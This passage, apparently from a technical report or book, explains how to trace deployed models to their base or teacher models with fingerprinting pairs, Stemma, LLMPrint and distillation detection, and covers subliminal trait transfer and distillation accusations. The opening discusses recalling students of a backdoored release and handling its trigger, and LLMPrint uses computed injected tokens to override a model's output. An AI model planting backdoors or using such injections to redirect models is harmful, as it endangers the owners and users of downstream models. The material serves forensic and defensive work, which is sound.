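Once the site has listed the declared students, it can search for the others. If their weights are public, it can compare them directly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to check a language model with 7 billion parameters, because it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of the full 15 gigabytes. The most popular 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories, about 44,000 in total, account for nearly all downloads. If each took two minutes, one computer could check them all in about two months, and a hundred computers could do it in less than a day.

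Investigators have to query models that companies offer only as services. For an image classifier, the investigator can make 50 fingerprinting pairs for the poisoned release, 50 for its clean twin and 50 for each of six unrelated teachers. These 400 pairs take 800 queries per service. The unrelated teachers are a control for services that give nearly every image the same label.

If a service matches either twin, the investigator should contact its owner and ask which file they used. If the match is false, the owner has only had to check their records, so a recall can rely on weaker evidence than a public accusation. A heavily fine-tuned student may not match, so for a public model, publishing a general warning is also worthwhile so that owners can check for themselves.

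Owners who confirm that they used the poisoned release can rebuild the student from the clean release with their own training data. This is safer than fine-tuning the existing student to try to remove the backdoor, especially if nobody has found the trigger.

Other attackers can also learn from a public warning which teacher to look for, then use the same fingerprinting pairs to find its students. The person who planted the backdoor doesn't need the pairs, since they can try the trigger on each service. If investigators have found the trigger, they should give it to the affected owners privately and publish it only after those owners have had time to replace their models.

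## Tracing a deployed language model to its base model

Fingerprinting pairs work on image classifiers because two labels either match or don't. A language model has no fixed list of labels and can word the same answer in many ways. Two unrelated models may also both reply "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. An investigator tracing a chatbot to its base model therefore first has to decide what to compare.

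### What alters the answers

Services use a number called the temperature to control how randomly a model picks its tokens. The model's raw scores are divided by the temperature before they are converted to probabilities. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10% at temperature 1, the same scores give about 68% and 32% at temperature 3, so the less likely token appears about three times as often. At the higher temperature, even two copies of the same model will often produce different text.

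A chat service also surrounds the user's text with markers that show who is speaking, and it often adds a system prompt, instructions the user doesn't see. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Qwen2.5, whose chat format adds a default system prompt that identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. A company can replace this text with another name, so a chatbot's answer about which model it is is weak evidence of its origin.

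A base model often has no chat format and continues whatever text it receives. The same question can therefore produce quite different output from a base model and a chatbot built on it, even if their weights are similar. Fine-tuning also changes the vocabulary, style and length of the replies.

### The attribution challenge

*Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes an early public test of whether anyone could trace models under these conditions. The contest opened at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2022 and ran for five weeks. Contestants had to match twelve anonymous fine-tuned language models with about a dozen public base models, including several versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

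Contestants could download the base models and query them freely. From the fine-tuned models they got only text, generated at a fixed temperature of 3. They were ranked by the number of correct matches, with ties going to whoever had sent the fewest queries to the fine-tuned models. Two of the fine-tuned models came from the same base, and one came from a base that wasn't on the list.

Thirteen teams took part. The table shows the top four and an automated baseline that the organisers ran for comparison.

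| Entry | Method | Correct out of 12 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | Manual | 7 | 1,212 |
| Second place | Manual | 6 | 168 |
| Third place | Manual | 6 | 244 |
| Fourth place | Automated | 6 | 1,084 |
| Organisers' baseline | Automated | 6 | 500,000 |

Across all the teams, 50 of the 156 answers (about a third) were correct. Answering "GPT-2" every time would have scored two.

The top three teams wrote their own prompts, read the replies and compared them with what developers had published about the base models. For example, a model whose training data ended before 2020 is unlikely to know about COVID-19, so a question about the pandemic could rule out some bases. Contestants also asked about the current president, tried Chinese and Indic languages, and looked for models that wrote computer code or dialogue. Two participants noticed that some fine-tuned models took much longer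 to load and failed more often, so they matched those models with the largest bases.

This worked because the candidates were few and were trained on noticeably different data, so a person could rule out several bases from one revealing reply. The automated methods mostly measured how similar two models' outputs were, which is difficult when a high temperature makes every reply erratic. The organisers' baseline, for instance, collected 100 continuations of each random string from every model and compared how often they began with each character. The first character contains very little of the information in a reply, which helps explain why the baseline needed so many queries.

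The manual methods correctly identified the base of only one more model, too small a lead to show that they are more accurate in general. It is clearer that they need fewer queries. But Merkhofer and colleagues point out that these methods won't scale to many more candidates, especially ones with overlapping training data. They also note that the methods don't produce a fingerprint that could positively identify a stolen model when elimination isn't possible.

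The easiest students to trace were one that wrote code and one that produced repetitive text. Nine teams traced each of them correctly. Four teams traced a GPT-2 student fine-tuned on film reviews, but none traced the GPT-2 student fine-tuned on medical preprints about COVID-19. Only one team recognised the model whose base was missing from the list.

Dhanani and Rafi (2022), whose team placed fourth, reasoned in *Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models* that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on the subject of the new training data. A model fine-tuned on medicine should still resemble its base when asked about literature. They didn't know any of the models' subjects, so they took nine queries from each of ten varied datasets. Sending these 90 queries to twelve models accounts for 1,080 of the 1,084 queries they used.

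They compared the replies in four ways. Two measured overlap in wording, one with scores from machine translation and the other with a method from document search. The third was a classifier trained to identify which base model had produced a text. The fourth used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each base model, so only this method could return "none of these".

### Classifiers that learn to recognise a base model

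In *Matching Pairs*, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) also started with a separate classifier for each base model. They collected ten base models and one fine-tuned version of each, and for every base they trained a version of BERT to distinguish its replies from those of the other nine. To trace a fine-tuned model, they ran all ten classifiers on its replies and chose the base whose classifier accepted the most.

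The best version traced eight of the ten models. The winning challenge entry's rules and a simple count of identical replies each traced five. The best classifiers learned first from the bases' replies to thousands of passages in a large text collection, then from their replies to about 150 prompts chosen to bring out what was unusual in each base's training data. Without the first stage, this approach traced at most six models.

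Ten models are too few for a precise ranking. The test was also easier than the challenge in one respect, because every student had exactly one base in the candidate set. More prompts didn't reliably help. Classifiers that used only passages from the text collection traced six models with 2,000 prompts but four with 10,000.

Foley and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the base models to see what made tracing harder. The content of the fine-tuning data mattered more than the length of training. One base model, a small multilingual one, became especially hard to recognise after fine-tuning on Tajik, a language missing from its original training data.

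Both the contestants and these classifiers looked for a recognisable style or body of knowledge. Newer methods restrict a model's output to a few possible answers, so investigators can compare language models almost as they would compare image classifiers.

### Is this model derived from that one?

Zhang and colleagues trace a model to its source with multiple-choice questions. Their method, Stemma, tests whether a suspect model makes the same unusual mistakes as a known source model. Correct answers are weak evidence of a model's origin because competent models tend to share them.

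The investigator needs the source model's token scores to choose the questions, but only text from the suspect. Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge with four options per question. It puts each question to the source model four times, moving the options round so that every option appears once as A, B, C and D. It then keeps the questions that meet three conditions:

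- The source picks the same wrong option in at least three of the four orders.
- On average, the source scores this option at least as highly as the best alternative.
- An unrelated model, by default Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, picks it in fewer than half of the orders.

Stemma ranks these questions, favouring those where the source's preference is strong and the unrelated model rarely shares it, and uses the top 40. The suspect then answers each of them in the same four orders, which takes 160 queries. The score is

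A = answers that match the source's wrong option / 160

A reply without a readable choice counts as a mismatch. Stemma also uses 100 other questions to find a question format that the suspect answers reliably. Testing all six formats would add 600 queries, so the full test needs several hundred queries.

Here is a smaller version with five questions and invented answers. Each letter refers to an original option, regardless of where that option appeared in the question. If original option B is listed first and the suspect model answers "A", the investigator records B.

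| Question | Source's wrong option | Suspect's answers | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B, B, B, B | 4 |
| 2 | D | D, D, D, A | 3 |
| 3 | A | A, A, A, A | 4 |
| 4 | C | C, C, unreadable, C | 3 |
| 5 | B | D, B, B, D | 2 |

The suspect matches on 16 of 20 answers, so A = 0.8. The investigator should compare this score with those of models known to be unrelated, using the same questions, rather than with the 0.25 that random choice would average, because many models choose some of the same wrong options. If ten unrelated models score between 0.2 and 0.45, the suspect's 0.8 is well outside that range.

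Ten comparison models can't support a very strong claim, however. An unrelated suspect model is as likely as any of the ten to have the highest score, so it would score highest by chance one time in eleven, or about 9% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take 99 comparison models.

The choice of questions affects how clearly a related model stands out from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed with its base, Qwen2.5-7B, 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B, which belongs to a different lineage, agreed with that same base 21 times. On the 40 questions that Stemma chose, the counts were 39 and 10.

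Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models came from seven lineages, each with a pretrained model, an instruction-tuned version and six other variants, such as fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations. Three of the lineages were Qwen models, which made false matches more likely. The researchers compared the pretrained model and the instruction-tuned version from each lineage with all the other models, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones.

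Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%) while wrongly accepting at most 1% of the unrelated pairs. Its AUC was 0.967, so a random related pair scored higher than a random unrelated one about 97% of the time. Random questions gave an AUC of 0.751 and detected only 14.3% of the related pairs at the same false positive rate.

The researchers chose this cut-off using the scores of the same pairs they evaluated, whereas an investigator has to choose one before testing the suspect. They also pool the results for fine-tunes, merges and quantizations, so the method may be weak on one of these despite the overall 87.8%. The distilled models in the test started from weights in their own lineage, which makes them easier to trace than students trained only on a teacher's outputs.

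A match doesn't show which model came first. The related pairs include some where the source was the instruction-tuned model and the suspect was its base, and others where the two models were siblings. An investigator needs other evidence, such as release dates, to show that the suspect came from the source.

### What a wrapper does to the test

Zhang and colleagues also tested four older methods on the same models. One, Model Provenance Testing, gives two models thousands of unfinished sentences and counts how often they predict the same next token. Another, LLMmap, sends only eight queries and uses a trained network to turn the replies into a fingerprint. The table shows the AUC when each model received prompts in its recommended format, a chat format for most, and when all models received plain text.

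| Method | Recommended formats | Plain text for all |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 0.652 |
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 0.988 |

With plain text, the older method of counting identical next tokens ranked the pairs slightly better than Stemma did, but Stemma detected more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate (89.8%, compared with 81.6% for counting). With the recommended formats, counting was barely better than guessing. A chat format changes the text before the first token of the reply, so a chatbot may begin with "Sure" where its base model would continue the sentence. An investigator who has the suspect model's weights can remove the chat format and use the simpler counting method, but someone with access only to a public chat service usually can't.

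The researchers then kept the weights fixed and changed how the models ran. They ran seven instruction-tuned models under eleven settings, including new system prompts, instructions to play a character or reason step by step, added search results, and different temperatures. Stemma detected 157 of 168 related pairs (93.5%) at a 1% false positive rate. The detection rate was higher than in the main test, probably because the suspects had the same weights as the instruction-tuned models.

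None of the eleven settings included an instruction to refuse unrelated questions. A bank's assistant may refuse questions that aren't about banking, and Stemma would count every refusal as a mismatch. A low score from a restricted product is therefore weak evidence that the product has a different base model.

### What token probabilities add

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps an investigator if the service reports token probabilities as well as text. Its method, LLMPrint, also needs the base model's weights. The investigator gives a model a specially computed prompt and has it choose between two words of the same kind, such as two animals.

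Each prompt consists of a short instruction to output a random word, followed by a string of tokens that the investigator computes from the base model. The computed tokens override the model's usual choice of word, which is why the study calls this prompt injection. The search for these tokens minimises

L = −log σ(z₁ − z₂) + α|z₁ − z₂| + β · max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z₁)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the base model's raw scores for the two words, zₖ runs over the scores of all other tokens, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The first term falls as the first word's lead grows, while the second rises with the gap between the two words. With α = 0.5, the value used in the study, the sum of these two terms is smallest when the scores are equal, so the search brings the two scores close together. The last term is zero once the first word is at least as likely as all tokens outside the pair combined. This term keeps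 other words from displacing the chosen pair after fine-tuning.

A near tie between two words helps identify the base model because an unrelated model may well prefer the other word. Stemma instead looks for strong preferences, which should be harder for fine-tuning to change. It uses an unrelated model to check that these preferences are unusual.

LLMPrint makes 300 prompts for each base and records which word the base prefers in each case. The score is the share of these preferences that the suspect shares. To set the cut-off, the researchers ran the prompts on 13 unrelated models and calculated

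cut-off = average score + 1.64 × standard deviation

If the unrelated models agreed with the base on 50% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the cut-off would be 58.2%. If these scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of unrelated models would score above the cut-off.

With token probabilities, the investigator can read the suspect's preference from one reply to each prompt, or 300 queries in total. With text only, they have to send each prompt 100 times and count the words, which takes 30,000 queries. The researchers tested both methods on 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized students of five bases, and the table shows the share they traced correctly.

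| Base model | Fine-tuned, probabilities | Fine-tuned, text only | Quantized, probabilities | Quantized, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.6% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 90.3% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 88.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 96.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

In total, the test matched 652 of 693 students (94%) to their base models using probabilities and 628 (91%) using text only. In 2,772 comparisons with students of other bases, it produced about three false matches with probabilities and about eight with text only. Probabilities therefore improve accuracy a little but mainly reduce the number of queries needed. On the researchers' hardware, a test took 14 seconds with probabilities and 28 minutes without.

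The investigator doesn't need the full list of probabilities. With only the top 20, the results for Llama-3-8B were the same on fine-tuned students and fell from 87.5% to 83.3% on quantized ones, a difference of one model out of 24. Sending each prompt more often can increase the false positive rate, which rose to 9.3% in one text-only test when the researchers doubled the number of samples from 100 to 200.

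The method also traced 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama-3-8B with others. Hu and colleagues found that the students it missed had often lost much of their general ability. The missed Mistral students scored about 20 percentage points lower than their base on MMLU. That explains some of the failures, but the Llama students missed in the text-only test had lost only seven points on average, so a model can escape detection and still be useful.

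The researchers did not test new system prompts. Zhang and colleagues included a version of LLMPrint in their comparison, and its AUC was only 0.551 across the changed system prompts and other settings. But to save computing time, they used 100 prompts per base instead of 300 and a much shorter search. This version also reached only 0.625 in the plain-text test, so its poor result is weak evidence of how well the full method would work with a system prompt.

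### Which candidates are ancestors?

The more candidates an investigator checks with a pairwise test, the more likely a false match becomes. Suppose the test has a false positive rate of 1% and the investigator tries 100 unrelated base models. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The candidates can also include several true ancestors of the model, such as a parent and a grandparent, and choosing only the best match would miss the others.

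Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare all the candidates at once and return a set of likely ancestors, which may be empty. Their method requires only the models' text output. In the simpler version, every model receives the same unfinished sentences and predicts one token for each. The distance between a candidate and the target, the model under investigation, is the share of sentences on which their tokens differ. A second version compares the meanings of the tokens, using another model to turn each one into a list of numbers.

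The method then repeats these steps:

1. Find the candidate closest to the target, relative to the average of all the remaining candidates and to how much the distances vary between sentences.
2. Shuffle the candidates' distances separately for each sentence, and check how often chance alone produces a candidate that stands out as much. The researchers do this 1,000 times.
3. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, move the closest candidate into the set and return to the first step. Otherwise, stop.

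Suppose five candidates agree with the target on 62%, 48%, 31%, 30% and 30% of the sentences. The first round would probably select the candidate with 62%, and the second round the one with 48%. The last three rates are so similar that the method might then stop, with two candidates selected.

The researchers prove that, as the number of sentences grows, the probability that the set contains every true ancestor is at least 95%. This guarantee doesn't limit how many other models are wrongly included, since a set containing every candidate would also satisfy it.

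The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance, so a parent and grandparent would have to be equally close to the target. But the researchers' measurements show that models resemble their parents more than their grandparents. A second proof allows for this difference and shows that the method finds exactly the right set of ancestors given enough sentences, but it assumes that every ancestor is closer than every unrelated candidate by a clear margin.

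That assumption may be false when an unrelated candidate comes from the same developer or learned from similar data. Some unrelated models will usually be a little closer to the target than others, and a test with enough sentences can detect even a small difference. A statistically significant result shows that one candidate is closer than the rest, but the target may not be derived from it.

The sets were nevertheless small in practice. Qiu and colleagues used 455 small language models from Hugging Face and about 100,000 sentences. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and had an average size of 2.1. Performance levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 sentences, depending on the number of ancestors.

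They also ran a yes-or-no test on 100 cases with a parent among the candidates and 100 without, counting any non-empty set as a sign of derivation. Precision and recall were both above 97%, so the method detected at least 97 of the 100 derived models and raised no more than about three false alarms among the others.

In a separate test of single pairs, LLMPrint classified 95% correctly when it had access to token probabilities. This supports the good results that Hu and colleagues reported for their own method.

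The set method was tested under favourable conditions. The models always chose their most likely token, which removed the randomness of sampling, and the 377 derived models among the 455 were all fine-tunes with a declared base. The results don't show how well the method handles quantized models or new system prompts. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, chat formats badly hurt next-token agreement, so the simpler version may have the same problem. Sending tens of thousands of queries to a commercial service could also attract attention.

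The other candidates in each set were unrelated to the target, so the experiments included none of its siblings. In a real investigation, a sibling might resemble the target as much as their common parent does, and the method could wrongly identify the sibling as an ancestor. Qiu and colleagues also cite an approach by Kuditipudi and colleagues that queries the suspect with the parent's training data, which could help an owner who has kept that data.

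Finally, the researchers suggest using the result of the first round as a "non-infringement score". If shuffling often produces a candidate that stands out as much as the closest one, they treat this as support for the developer's claim of independence. The average score was above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and near zero for the others. But a high score shows only that none of the tested candidates stood out, so a developer could get one by leaving the real base model off the list.

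## Students trained only on a teacher's outputs

A distilled student may share no weights with its teacher. In that case it computes its own features, so two images that produce the same features in the teacher may not do so in the student. Investigators have to look for other traits the student may have picked up, such as the teacher's style, its mistakes or the probabilities it gives to particular outputs. The teacher's provider can also search its records for the queries used to train the student.

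Most of this evidence can also arise innocently, when a student learns from web pages or public datasets that already contain the teacher's answers. In that case, the student's developer may never have queried the teacher.

### Style and sentence structure

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested whether a student's text reveals its teacher. They trained each student, a copy of GPT-2, on the outputs of one of five larger open models: Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Llama 3. The students learned to write summaries, answer questions or follow instructions. Random guessing would identify the correct teacher 20% of the time.

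The obvious comparisons failed to identify the teacher. Similarity between the student's and each teacher's text did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.52. On one set of questions, a student of the smaller Llama wrote text closer to the larger Llama's (0.71) than to its own teacher's (0.65). Checking which teacher gave the student's text the highest probability didn't work either. Gemma, for example, gave low probability to its own student's summaries.

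Grammar was more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old cat slept" became determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' texts and trained a simple classifier to predict a text's teacher from these patterns. The table compares its accuracy on the students' texts with that of a classifier that used the words themselves.

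| Task | Words | Grammatical patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news | 58% | 60% |
| Summaries of medical papers | 68% | 71% |
| Summaries of film reviews | 44% | 54% |
| Questions, CommonsenseQA | 56% | 69% |
| Questions, OpenBookQA | 48% | 51% |
| Questions, QuaRel | 50% | 59% |
| General instructions | 56% | 55% |

These results are well above chance, but even the best has an error rate of nearly 30%. The classifier also has to pick one of the five teachers, with no option for "none of these". Wadhwa and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning, a mixture of teachers, or teachers that learned from the same data could all obscure the pattern. Accidental resemblance is a particular problem for recent students, because any model trained on recent web text has learned from a lot of chatbot prose.

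### Shared mistakes and borrowed names

An unusual mistake is better evidence of a model's origin than a common phrase. A student trained on a teacher's answers should learn some of the teacher's mistakes, which a test like Stemma could detect. But the distilled models in Stemma's results had also inherited weights, so those results don't show how well the test works on students that learned only from outputs.

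A student can copy a teacher's mistakes only on subjects the developer asked the teacher about. If the developer collected answers to maths problems, the investigator should test maths, since the teacher's errors about history probably never reached the student. Two models may also share a false claim because both learned it from the same website. Investigators can check for this by testing models released before the suspected teacher. If several of them make the same mistake, the student could have learned it without that teacher.

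A chatbot that gives a rival's name as its own attracts more attention than one that repeats the rival's errors, but the name is weaker evidence that the developer used the rival as a teacher. The developer may have trained the chatbot on conversations that included the rival's name, but the chatbot could also have learned from chat transcripts on the web that this name often follows "I am". A correct name is also weak evidence that the developer didn't use a teacher, because a developer can search the training data for the teacher's name and replace it.

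### Unusually close probabilities

If the teacher reports probabilities, an investigator can compare numbers instead of words. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the student's probability for label i and qᵢ is the candidate teacher's. D is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose the student gives "dog", "wolf" and "cat" probabilities of 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04. One candidate gives 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. All three models answer "dog", but D is about 0.0004 for the first candidate and 0.14 for the second.

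Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, used this measure on image classifiers. They assumed the investigator has the student's weights and can query the candidate teachers, but has none of the training data. They used the student's weights to train a network that generates images the student classifies confidently, then looked for the candidate whose probabilities on those images were closest to the student's.

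The researchers tested 48 students on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of four teachers, four student architectures and three ways of distilling. With 100 generated images, the method identified the right teacher 87% of the time. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, it was right 75% of the time with three candidates. The students often had a different architecture from their teacher, so the method doesn't depend on the two sharing one.

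It also traced ten public image generators to their teachers without error when it used 50 or more images. However, developers built three of these students by removing blocks from the teacher, so those three probably resembled it partly for reasons other than distillation.

Two models can give close probabilities simply because they have the same architecture and training data. Shi and colleagues examined this by varying how much a student learned from its teacher. The student minimised

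(1 − λ) · error on the correct labels + λ · distance from the teacher's probabilities

When λ was below 0.5, the student could be at least as far from its own teacher as from an independently trained model with the student's architecture, so the method can fail. A developer who uses the teacher only to supplement correct labels may therefore leave too little trace to detect.

The researchers also judged, for 30 pairs of image generators, whether the student came from the teacher. They were right 86% of the time with 50 images. Only ten of the pairs were related, so always answering "no" would have been right 67% of the time.

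### Comparing a language model with its earlier version

Probabilities are harder to interpret for language models, because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, usually an earlier version of the student. They send prompts to each candidate teacher and score each answer by subtracting the student's loss from the reference model's, as in membership inference with a base model. A high score means the student predicts the answer much better than the reference model does.

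Suppose a student's loss on teacher A's answers is 0.80, down from 0.90 in the earlier version, and its loss on teacher B's answers is 1.05, down from 1.60. The scores are the drops in loss, 0.10 for A and 0.55 for B. B is the more likely teacher, even though the student's loss is lower on A's answers, because the student has learned much more about B's way of writing.

The researchers made 24 students from four small models, training each student on about 1,000 maths answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 that improved. Their method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19, even though they tested each student on problems it hadn't been trained on. Picking the teacher by the student's raw loss failed for every student of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

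The method also worked on seven models that others had trained. Six were distilled models published by DeepSeek, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. For each one, the method identified R1 as the teacher from ten candidates, which included models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

But the test needed R1's reasoning, the long working before its final answer. With only the final answers, accuracy fell to zero. On one set of problems, R1 wrote about 5,100 words on average, and only about 280 of them were the final answer. Many closed models show users at most a summary of their reasoning, so outsiders can't run the test properly on them. The provider could run it with its own unpublished reasoning, but nobody else could check the result.

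The investigator also needs a suitable reference model and the student's loss on chosen text, which usually requires having the student's weights. For a student of GPT-OSS-120B built from an instruction-tuned Llama model, accuracy was 100% with that Llama model as the reference and 0% with the version from before instruction tuning.

In one experiment, 32 examples were enough to rank the correct teacher first. A test this sensitive might also detect a teacher's answers that reached a student by accident, although they would be far more diluted among ordinary web text. Even a correct match shows only that the student learned from the teacher's outputs, not who collected them.

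### When the teacher may be missing

So that the test can answer "none of these", Rawat and colleagues required the best candidate to lead the second-best by a minimum margin on two separate sets of prompts. They then removed the true teacher from the candidates and counted how often the test wrongly named another. The last column shows the results when they set the margin without using any students of the true teacher.

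| True teacher | Students traced | False attributions, teacher used to set the margin | False attributions, teacher not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The last column applies to an investigator who has never seen a student of the true teacher. In that column, five of 19 tests identified the wrong teacher. Every model in this experiment was distilled from a teacher, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an investigator using the test would wrongly accuse a developer who hadn't distilled.

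The test did better on the seven models trained by others, tracing six of them. When the researchers removed R1, it identified no teacher. But they had set the margin using other students of R1. With a margin taken from their own 19 students, the test was right in only 15 of 28 cases, about as good as a coin toss.

The researchers also tested three models whose origins are disputed or unknown. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, matched R1 best. The release dates are consistent with QwQ-32B having trained on R1's outputs, since R1 came out between the QwQ preview, which served as the reference, and the final version. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview were among the closest matches. For GPT-OSS, the closest matches were R1 and the QwQ preview, but the only OpenAI model available as a reference was GPT-2 XL, which is far too old to be reliable.

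A second clue to R1's origin comes from o1's frequent use of unusual characters. The researchers measured how much better a model predicted o1's text with these characters intact than with plain codes in their place. The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's outputs, and at most 0.037 for nine models they considered unrelated. R1's gap was much larger, at 0.937, but its reference was a much older DeepSeek model, and newer web text alone might have taught R1 to expect such characters.

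Rawat and colleagues call these three cases a preliminary exploration. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of distillation. The team has published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues. For example, they told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, even opening its replies with "Purrfect!"

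The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in a Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues found that it depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d as it acquires the trait. On an input x, the teacher's outputs change by about J(x)d, where J(x) is a table showing how much each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on x, its weights change by

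s = η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) d

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

d · s = η · ‖J(x)d‖²

This can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, even if x has nothing to do with the trait. If the student has a different base, its weights don't correspond to the teacher's and the argument fails. The calculation covers only one small step, and it fits a teacher that acquired its trait by fine-tuning better than one that was only told to like cats.

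Someone tracing a flaw therefore can't always treat weights and outputs as separate ways for it to pass between models. Suppose a company fine-tunes two models from the same base and trains the second on outputs of the first. Removing every visible sign of a flaw from those outputs might not keep the flaw out of the second model. An investigator who finds a flaw in one model should also check models from the same base that were trained on its outputs.

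An inherited trait might also suggest that two models share a base, but its absence would be only weak evidence that they don't, since the transfer doesn't always happen. The 2026 paper argues that this transfer is an artifact of LoRA. If so, students trained in other ways may be less likely to inherit traits.

### What an attacker gains

Identifying the teacher probably helps an attacker less when the student was distilled from it than when the student shares its weights. If the teacher is a closed commercial model, the attacker can't download it to calculate adversarial examples or use it as the starting point for a stolen copy. Even if the attacker has the teacher's weights, an image made to match another image's features in the teacher may have quite different features in the student.

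Attacks on the teacher's decision boundary are more promising because the student learned to give the same answers. How well these attacks transfer to the student depends on how closely it follows the teacher on unusual inputs. The BERT copies that Krishna and colleagues made followed the original much less closely on nonsensical questions than on real ones, even when they shared its base. A student with a different base might follow its teacher even less closely.

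A student trained only on a teacher's predictions can still expose private data. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) studied teachers trained on sensitive records and found that, for some of those records, an attacker could infer from the student that the teacher had been trained on them. The student's own training examples had little protection either. These results don't measure how much an attacker gains by identifying the teacher.

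### What access logs show

The provider of a closed model has evidence that nobody else can collect. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

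Anthropic cites evidence from logs, including internet addresses and request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Some of the requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

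The statement doesn't include the logs, so outsiders can't check them. It also doesn't include a comparison of Claude's answers with those of the accused companies' models. Logs can be evidence that somebody collected outputs, but not of what that person later did with them. Developers also query rival models to test them or get programming help, and Anthropic says that the services reselling access mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

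Ordinary testing is a poor explanation for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, especially as Anthropic says their timing matched the company's product plans. Testing is harder to rule out for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the total. That was still far more than the roughly 1,000 answers that improved the small student models tested by Rawat and colleagues, though a large model may need far more answers than a small one.

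### Other accusations and the replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that OpenAI did not explain its claims in as much detail as Anthropic later did.

In a 12 February 2026 letter to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, which describes Chinese companies using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get around access restrictions, so this is again evidence about access. The article also notes that the American developers are widely accused of training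 on other people's data without permission.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen lab of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. If Qwen models did learn from Claude, the more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen may carry some of Claude's influence, even though their developers didn't need to query Claude. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from China's state-run Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In the article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

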